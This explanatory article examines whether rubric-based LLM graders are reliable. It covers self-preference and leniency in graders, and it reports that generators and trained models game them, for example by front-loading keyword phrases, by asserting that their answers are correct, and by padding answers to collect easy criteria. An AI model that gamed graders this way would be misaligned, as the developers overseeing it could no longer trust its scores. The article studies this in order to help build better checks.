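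The Qwen model almost never fails good work, but it would be poor at keeping out bad work. Each row adds up to 100%, so the last two columns are shares of all verdicts, not the false-pass and false-fail rates used in the arithmetic above. GPT-5's 4.4% would mean a false-pass rate of 8.8% if half of the criteria really failed, and 44% if only a tenth did.

Running the grader more than once also helps. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, repeated an unchanged comparison of models' answers and found that the total score moved by about one point, while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. A steady total is enough for ranking two models, but a developer who passes or rejects each page needs steady individual verdicts too.

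These rates apply only to the combination of generator, grader, instructions and pass rule that was tested. A developer who changes any of them needs to check again, preferably on new held-out work, because they will gradually tune the system to the held-out set if they reuse it after every change.

### When a model revises its work to raise the score

A grader calibrated on first drafts may not be accurate on later ones. If the generator revises the bakery page after each grade, it keeps the revisions that the grader scores highly, including those scored highly by mistake.

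*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that three models, all now old, scored their own translations higher than a human grader did, and that the gap grew as they revised. Each model translated a sentence, listed the errors in its translation, revised it, and kept the revision only if its own score for the translation improved. The scale ran from −25 to 0, with 5 points off for a major error and 1 for a minor one. One graduate student scored 50 Yoruba-to-English translations by each model, before any revision and after ten rounds. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the student's grew from 8.1 points to 14.6. Gemini's gap grew from 9.6 to 17.6 and GPT-3.5's from 19.6 to 21.9, and none of the translations had measurably improved.

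One sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes. GPT-4 translated this as "we have four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", and both GPT-4 and the student scored the translation −11. Two revisions later, "At this point" had become "Presently" and "he added" had become "he elaborated". The meaning was still backwards and the student still gave it −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect score of 0. More generally, an automatic measure found that the revised translations had become more fluent.

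Xu and colleagues call this growing gap "self-bias", but their main experiment compares model and human scores only on each model's own work, so the gap could reflect leniency towards all work rather than self-preference. Selection also inflates the scores. When Llama 2 7B chose the best of 32 translations by its own scores, its gap was 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single translation. Even a grader with no average bias would overrate the winner somewhat, because picking the highest score tends to pick a translation that was scored too high.

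All three models' translations improved on revision when a separate model that could see a correct translation gave accurate feedback on the errors. The bakery's developer doesn't have that kind of answer key.

### Better wording without better work

*CARE* (2026) describes gaming as satisfying the letter of a criterion while violating its intent. Often the easiest way to do this is to change the wording. In one of Wahi's tests, a grader compared an agent's explanations with those of human reviewers. The grader weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimiser exploited this by changing the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with stock phrases containing them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no better at finding faults.

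A model can also claim that its work is good. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that trained models earned credit this way, by stating that their answers were correct or met the requirements. When a grader marked the answers again, with instructions not to reward such claims alone and to quote the text that supported each verdict, the scores fell. A program can check that each quotation appears in the work. For the bakery page, the equivalent is to ignore the generator's note that "all buttons have been tested" and require a record of the click.

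Rajasekaran saw criteria shape the work in a less deceptive way. The generator could read the design criteria, and phrases such as "the best designs are museum quality" pushed its pages towards one particular look. It may just have been following the phrase as an instruction rather than exploiting the grader. But if a bakery, a bank and a museum all get the same elegant page, the designs lose some of the originality the criteria were supposed to encourage. Describing the quality ("the design suits this particular business") seems safer than naming a style, though Rajasekaran didn't test this.

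### Criteria under pressure from training

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure over hundreds of rounds. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the grader newly marked as met and measured how many of those passes all three leading models rejected. On medical questions, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one.

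They used a model to sort more than 53,000 of these false passes by cause. In about 36%, the criterion had several parts and the grader accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something related but not specific enough. The proportions were similar for both graders. A developer can address the first cause by splitting a criterion such as "the button opens a form and the form accepts an order" into two.

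A stronger grader didn't solve the whole problem. After a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the three leading models preferred its answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the criteria. Without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% was on criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. Lists of criteria for web pages can have the same gap. If every criterion checks only whether something is present, a generator can raise its score by adding sections, even when visitors can no longer find what they came for.

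How the criteria are combined matters here too. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on medical questions, using the same criteria but different ways of turning them into a reward. It then tested the answers against doctors' criteria held out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Another model applied these criteria, so the scores aren't doctors' own verdicts.

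| Training reward | Score on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria, each counted only if all its criteria hold | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 |

Under the weighted sum, the model could miss the most important decision and make up the points with easy advice. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Changing the weights didn't help, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss, because an easy criterion no longer earned points by itself.

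These results count against adding up separate criteria during training, but they don't show that strict requirements are best. Giving one score for the whole list worked as well as grouping the criteria, and so did giving partial credit within each group. Every trained version remained well below the untrained model. In science, where the criteria demanded real derivations, grouping them without rewriting them recovered little of the lost performance. For a final pass-or-fail decision, the case for a strict rule depends more on whether some faults, such as false allergen information, are unacceptable however good the rest of the page is.

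Since the generator is optimised to raise the score, a rising score doesn't prove that the work is better. A developer also needs a second grader that the generator hasn't been optimised against. Yang and colleagues track what they call the overclaim fraction, the share of criteria that the training grader passes but a stronger grader from another family rejects. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) instead had two outside models score the answers without seeing the criteria. The study trained models to rewrite search queries, some with a reward based on criteria and others with a reward based only on retrieval results. Training with criteria led to slightly higher quality scores, 0.755 compared with 0.743 in one pair of runs, so it can bring gains that outside graders also recognise.

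The most direct check for the bakery page is to have people label samples of both first drafts and final versions, then calculate the false-pass rate for each. If the rate is higher for the final versions, some of the apparent improvement came from the grader's mistakes. The earlier versions are also worth keeping, since Rajasekaran sometimes preferred one from the middle of a run.

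## Whether separate criteria reduce the generosity

Grading by separate criteria still depends on the grader's verdict on each one. If the grader is as generous about the "Order" button as it was about the whole bakery page, splitting the question helps little. Researchers have tested this fairly directly for self-preference, but the evidence on leniency is more indirect.

### Four ways to use the same criteria

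In the most thorough test of self-preference, Pombal and colleagues had twelve models grade their own and one another's work against yes-or-no criteria. To see whether the form of the question mattered, they had nine of the models grade the same responses to written instructions in four ways. (They left out GPT-5 and the two Claude models to save money.)

- The grader judges one criterion at a time, yes or no.
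- The grader judges all the criteria in one request, with a yes or no for each.
- The grader gives a direct score by reporting how many criteria the response meets, such as "2/3".
- The grader compares two responses and picks the one that meets the criteria better.

Self-preference was much stronger in the pairwise comparisons than in the other three formats, perhaps because a grader recognises its own response more easily beside a competing one. But the direct score showed about as little self-preference as the separate verdicts.

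Graders used the same criteria in all four formats, whether they saw the criteria one at a time or together, so the experiment doesn't compare grading with and without criteria. The reduction in self-preference came from judging each response alone, which a developer can do with a single score.

Decomposition also had little chance to help on this task. The 541 prompts contain 834 instructions, or about 1.5 each, and when a prompt has only one instruction, "1/1" and "yes" are the same answer. Replacing "is this page beautiful?" with twenty narrower questions is a much bigger change, and we can't infer its effect from this experiment.

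Judging one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than judging all the criteria together. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a grader to explain away its own failure. Separate requests also limit the halo effect and help small graders, so this small difference is a weak reason to avoid them.

When separate verdicts overrated a grader's own response, they turned a loss into a tie in at least 88% of cases for every grader. A tie distorts a ranking of models less than a false win does, but this doesn't help with a pass-or-fail decision, because the worse response then passes whenever the better one does.

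### Self-preference on questions with right answers

The graders judged three kinds of work, one criterion at a time. The table shows the self-preference ratio (how many times as likely a grader is to pass a failure when the work is its own) for five of the twelve graders, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Grader | Written instructions | Code | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
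| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

Eight of the twelve graders clearly favoured their own programs, although each criterion was a unit test with a definite result. The bias depends on the task. Llama 4 Maverick favoured its own programs but graded its own medical answers more harshly than other models'.

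A program could check every coding criterion by running the test, but the graders had to predict the result by reading the code. A precise criterion specifies what to look for, but if the grader has the same misunderstanding that caused the bug, the criterion won't correct it.

### How far to trust the ratio of 20

GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed, compared with 252 of the 17,722 tests that unrelated models' code failed. The second rate is so low that the ratio between the two depends on the method of averaging. Pombal and colleagues averaged the other models' individual rates, which gives 1.9% and a ratio of 20. Pooling all 17,722 tests gives 1.4% and a ratio of about 27.

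The confidence interval of 17 to 25 is probably too narrow because it was calculated as if each verdict were independent. The 5,685 tests belong to only 177 problems, or about 32 per problem. A program with one bug can fail dozens of tests, and a grader that overlooks the bug may wrongly pass all of them. If GPT-5's broken programs had failed every test, its 337 failures would have come from only ten or eleven programs. The actual number of programs is likely higher, but the 337 verdicts still amount to fewer than 337 independent observations.

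Strong models also tend to make subtler mistakes. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often the twelve graders judged them correctly, then recalculated the ratio within each group. For GPT-5, it was about 14 in the two hardest groups with enough data, 7 in the next, and 0 in an easier one, where GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. For GPT-oss-120B, it fell from 6 overall to 1.1 in the hardest of these groups. Difficulty therefore explains some of the self-preference, perhaps most of GPT-oss-120B's on the hardest programs, but not GPT-5's.

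When GPT-5's verdict on its own programs became one of five votes on a panel of graders from different model families, the ratio fell from 20 to 4.2. That is a far larger improvement than anyone has shown from changing the criteria. But a majority needs three votes, so each time the panel passed one of GPT-5's failed programs, at least two other graders must have passed it too. GPT-5's bias therefore can't be the whole reason for the remaining 4.2.

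On written instructions, none of the five members' ratios changed significantly when the panel decided. Pombal and colleagues credit the benefit of panels mainly to accurate members, based on a regression covering 2,497 possible panels. But as they describe it, the regression predicts the average ratio of the individual members, not the ratio of the panel's joint verdict, and more accurate members had higher ratios. The regression is therefore a poor guide to choosing a panel.

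They also suggest checking how often graders disagree about a criterion. Dropping the written instructions that graders disagreed about most lowered self-preference. A developer who doesn't want to drop an important requirement could rewrite it or replace it with a test.

### Medical criteria without an answer key

GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of 4.6 points out of 100 on HealthBench, which is the result most relevant to graders of open-ended work. The bonus is how much higher GPT-5 scored itself than a panel did, after subtracting the average difference between GPT-5's scores and the panel's to remove general leniency or strictness.

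Other companies' models also scored GPT-5 higher than the panel did. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it an extra 1.9 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 an extra 1.0. Some of GPT-5's bonus may therefore reflect the panel underrating good answers. But the panel included another OpenAI model, which could hide part of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues removed that model from the panel, GPT-5's self-preference ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

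Not every grader favored itself, either. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher than its general strictness would predict, but five of the twelve graders scored themselves slightly lower than predicted, including Gemma 3 12B, which was 2.1 points lower.

HealthBench is also useful for asking which criteria invite self-preference. Some of its criteria are negative, which means they describe a fault, such as being too wordy, and an answer loses points for meeting them. A biased grader can then help itself by denying that the fault is present. Pombal and colleagues modelled 211,872 verdicts from 400 conversations and estimated how much each property of a criterion increased a grader's extra generosity to itself. Their results include odds ratios, where 1 means no increase:

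| Property | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1–38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1–4.1 |

The effect of negative criteria is real but too small to justify removing them. They also help prevent the long, inaccurate answers that a list rewarding only content can encourage.

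The estimated effect for the communication theme is large, but its interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. HealthBench also labels criteria by the quality they test, and self-preference showed no clear pattern across those labels. Criteria about communication quality were no more prone to it than criteria about accuracy. Matters of taste plausibly leave more room for bias, but these results only weakly support that idea.

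### Medical rankings with and without criteria

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models ranked one another's answers to 620 questions from doctors. Each grader first scored every answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness, then ranked the answers from best to worst. For a random 100 of the questions, the graders also ranked the same answers without criteria.

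With the criteria, graders placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than outside graders did (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), compared with 1.26 positions without them (1.16 to 1.36). Seven of the eight graders still clearly favoured their own answers without the criteria. The exception was Qwen 3.8 27B, which also had the smallest bias in the main condition.

The study's result rules out a large benefit from this particular set of criteria, used in this way. That is a narrower claim than the study's conclusion that "rubric design is not an effective tool for controlling self-preference". If we treat the two estimates as independent, the difference of 0.04 has a margin of error of about 0.11, so the criteria could have lowered the bias by up to 0.15 positions (about 12%) or raised it slightly.

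The graders didn't have to follow their own scores when they ranked the answers. A grader could score its own answer third and still rank it first because it thought the answer was best overall. The ranking was therefore still a holistic judgment, made after the scoring. In the bakery example, a grader could assess the button and the layout, then ignore both assessments when deciding whether the page is good.

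The form barely changed the rankings, so it could hardly have removed a bias in them. Graders made the same choice between two answers with and without the form 91.5% of the time, so only two or three of the 28 pairs in each ranking switched places. Some of those switches may be due to chance, since the study ran each condition once.

The five scales are also very broad. The question "How useful is the response for providing high-quality clinical care?" is nearly as open as asking which answer is best. And the graders saw all the answers side by side, which is close to the pairwise format in which Pombal and colleagues found the most self-preference.

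A second experiment in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggests that the bias would have remained even if the ranking had followed the scores. The same eight models played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient, then scored and ranked one another's consultations on the same five qualities. They placed their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 positions higher than outsiders did, depending on how much of the conversation they saw. When the researchers put each grader's scores on a common scale, the scores also favoured the grader's own work, by 0.25 to 0.30 on that scale. A ranking calculated from those scores would therefore also be biased. The experiment had no condition without criteria, so we can't tell whether the scores were less biased than an overall impression would have been.

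Separate criteria might bring all the graders closer to doctors' judgments, even if they don't change how much a grader favours itself compared with other models. The rankings alone can't show whether they do, and the doctors' review is unfinished.

### A prompt that names five qualities

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that judging answers by a similar set of qualities substantially reduced models' preference for their own. The researchers measured how often a model picked its own answer over an equally good one. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points out of 10.

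Each of the 20 models then compared its own answer with an equal one, in both orders, and the researchers counted how often it chose its own both times. They subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own:

bias = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing another model's designated answer

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of these comparisons and another model's designated answer in 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points, meaning it tended to choose other models' answers. Eight of the 20 models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral.

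The researchers changed the prompt for four models with a high bias, asking them to decide which answer was better on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before making a final choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead sometimes increased it slightly.

Most of that average comes from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. Bias in the other three models fell by only about 19% on average, or about 10% if the 31.5% refers to the four models' combined bias. One of the three, Gemma 3 12B, also failed the study's test of whether a model could recognise a clearly better answer. Yang and colleagues call the bias scores of such models practically meaningless.

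It is also doubtful whether this was decomposition. The paper describes a majority vote over five separate verdicts. But under the prompt printed in its appendix, the grader outputs only a single letter, "A" or "B", based on overall quality, which would leave no separate verdicts to count. If the researchers used that prompt, the grader made one overall choice with a list of things to consider.

The bias may also have fallen because the grader was using the same five qualities that GPT-5 and Gemini had scored to decide which answers were equal. A grader that pays attention to those qualities should agree more often that the two answers are equal, and so pick its own less consistently. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the grader moving closer to the reference models' idea of quality, which isn't necessarily fairer.

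These results don't really conflict with the medical study. Yang and colleagues chose models with a strong bias and found a large effect in one of them, while *The Judge Is Not Impartial* averaged over eight newer models and found almost no effect. Naming some qualities in the prompt is worth testing because it takes little effort and may help a particular grader, but a developer shouldn't expect it to remove the bias.

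### Leniency about one requirement at a time

The raw false-pass rates that Pombal and colleagues report show that graders can be extremely lenient even when each question has a definite answer. Such questions might be expected to make a lenient grader stricter, since "does the text avoid commas?" leaves less room for generosity than "is the text good?"

When grading whether other models had followed written instructions, GPT-5 wrongly passed 15% of failures and GPT-oss-120B 18%. The two Claude models passed 37% and 40%, and the other eight graders passed between 62% and 96%. Those eight still judged 84–89% of all the criteria correctly, because most responses followed their instructions, so "yes" was usually right. On code, Llama 4 Scout passed 68% of other models' failed tests.

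Some of this apparent leniency may come from graders failing to notice errors. A model can't reliably count the words in a long text without working through it, and in the prompt for written instructions, the researchers told graders to return only the verdict. A grader that misses a failure will judge that the response followed its instructions. More reasoning seems to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on these criteria rose from 84% to 92% when the researchers set it to reason with low effort instead of leaving it on its default setting.

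The grader became more accurate, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56, probably because reasoning helped it catch more of other models' failures than of its own.

A script grades criteria like these better than any model does. Splitting a standard into criteria helps here mainly because it shows which parts a program can check.

### A marking scheme that didn't help

Even official criteria can fail when the work is too hard for the grader to judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, GPT-4o graded three papers from the Polish legal exam, each a written judgment in a public procurement dispute. It used eight criteria from the examining committee's own documents and still overrated all three papers. The table lists the committee's mark first and GPT-4o's second, and combines the four small criteria for language.

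| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1's paper | Claude 4 Sonnet's paper | Bielik's paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Logical flow (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

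The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three papers, but the committee failed them all. Claude's paper got the highest total, and the paper by Bielik, a small Polish model, got by far the most undeserved marks, so GPT-4o was not favouring its own company's model.

The separate criteria do show where GPT-4o was generous. It was close to the committee on the language of the two stronger papers, and stricter than the committee on the construction of GPT-4.1's judgment. Two criteria, legal provisions and facts, account for 50 of the 51 extra marks it gave GPT-4.1. A developer who saw only the total of 88 could not tell where the extra marks came from, but one who saw the separate marks would know that GPT-4o can be trusted to grade the language but not the law.

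Requiring 80% on legal provisions would not have corrected these verdicts, since GPT-4o gave all three papers 28 out of 30 on that criterion. The committee could also disqualify a paper for a fundamental error, and said it would have disqualified all three, but that rule works only if the grader notices the error.

Better criteria might have helped. The criterion on legal provisions combined three requirements in one question, whether the paper used "existing, necessary and applicable laws". The committee found that Claude's paper cited articles that don't exist. With a separate criterion for whether each cited article exists, a grader could have checked them in a legal database. Whether an article applies to the dispute would still need legal judgment.

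The study covers only three papers and one grader, GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It also has no overall mark from GPT-4o without the criteria, so GPT-4o may have been even more generous without them. The mathematics graders in *RealMath-Eval* had marks set for every step and still gave students too many, and the codebase grader was still too generous with Wahi's score caps, but those experiments had no such comparison either. Together, these results show that graders can be too generous even with criteria, but not how much the criteria reduce the generosity.

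### When criteria make graders too strict

Graders with written criteria don't always err on the generous side. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared several graders with human raters on 5,003 verdicts about essays, chatbot replies and other work, drawn from seven public benchmarks. The graders included fast, cheap versions of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1, as well as two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without explanation.

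Seven of the nine sets of work mainly used graded levels rather than yes-or-no criteria. On six of those seven, the three language models and one of the decision models, Jev, rated the work lower on average than people did. The gap was especially clear on essays by language learners. The three language models chose exactly the same level as the human raters for only 14–30% of criteria, whereas one human rater matched the average of the others 51% of the time.

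The researchers suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. An experienced rater may know that a few small grammatical slips are normal at a given level, while a model with only the description may deduct for each one. On the bakery page, a designer would accept one deliberately large gap between photos, but a grader that checks whether all the gaps are equal would fail the page. Adding criteria to reduce leniency can therefore replace false passes with false fails, particularly if there are no examples to explain each level.

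A marking scheme also didn't lead to obvious inflation on the Thai bar exam. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, models and examiners worked from the same question, marking rules and official answer. For the candidate's answer with the missing citation, described earlier, three leading models gave marks between those of the strictest and the most generous examiner. This is only one answer, but it makes the Polish result harder to treat as typical of all graders with official criteria.

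### The same criteria, the same mistakes

Graders using clear criteria can still make the same mistakes, so a second grader may not catch what the first one missed. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined the wrong verdicts in which Jev, a decision model, was most confident. Language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent of Jev's. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the rate was 87%, compared with an expected 48%.

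On the criteria with graded levels, the graders also agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. Some of this may come from the human labels, since graders that all disagree with a questionable label appear to share an error. But using more expensive models from the same three companies didn't solve the problem, because they gave the same answers.

The researchers' main findings were also the same whether they gave the language models one criterion per request or the whole list at once. They call the second version "holistic", but it still produced a separate verdict on each criterion. They also cite earlier work on CheckEval, a method that uses yes-or-no checklists, as evidence that these raise agreement between graders. Agreement helps keep scores stable, but graders can agree and still wrongly pass flawed work.

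### How to test criteria against leniency

A developer could test whether separate criteria reduce leniency by using 200 bakery pages that people have already labelled good or bad. The same grader would judge each page twice, each time in a fresh conversation. Once it would give an overall pass or fail, and once it would judge each criterion separately and a program would apply the pass rule. The developer would then compare both sets of verdicts with the labels.

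The false-pass rate alone can't show whether separate criteria reduce the generosity. Requiring a page to pass every criterion lowers that rate even if the grader is no better at seeing faults, and it also rejects more good pages. A developer could get a similar effect by keeping the overall grade and raising the pass mark from 6 to 8.

A fair comparison therefore sets both methods to reject the same share of good pages, say 10%, and measures which one passes fewer bad pages. In one of the runs, the overall grader should also get the same list of criteria. Otherwise, an improvement could come from telling the grader what matters, which doesn't require separate verdicts. In Huang and colleagues' study of app and website designs, naming six qualities produced about half of the gain in agreement with designers.

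That study is encouraging about accuracy, but it measured which of two designs the graders preferred. A grader can put every pair in the right order and still pass all the bad pages. Zhang and colleagues' results are more relevant because they show that the form of the criteria affects leniency, at least in a small grader. But their comparison didn't include an overall grade.

### What criteria do for each fault

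The case for separate criteria is clearest for critique–verdict mismatch, because a program can apply the pass rule to whatever the grader records, and weakest for self-attribution bias, because the work stays in the grader's own turn even with criteria.

| Fault | What separate criteria change | Strength of the evidence | What does more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Little by themselves. Judging each piece of work alone helps more than splitting the question | Moderate. The bias survives even checkable criteria, but the studies changed other things along with the criteria | Running tests where they exist; otherwise a capable grader from another family |
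| Leniency | They show where the grader is too kind. A strict pass rule stops more bad work, and more good work too | Strong that leniency survives criteria; weak on how much they remove | Tests and lookups for facts, and a pass mark set with human labels |
| Self-attribution bias | Probably nothing | Weak. This is an inference from the cause of the bias | Grading in a fresh conversation |
| Critique–verdict mismatch | A yes-or-no verdict is easier to keep in line with the comments than a score is | Moderate for consistency, which can improve without the verdict becoming correct | A program that applies the pass rule, with vetoes or caps for serious faults |
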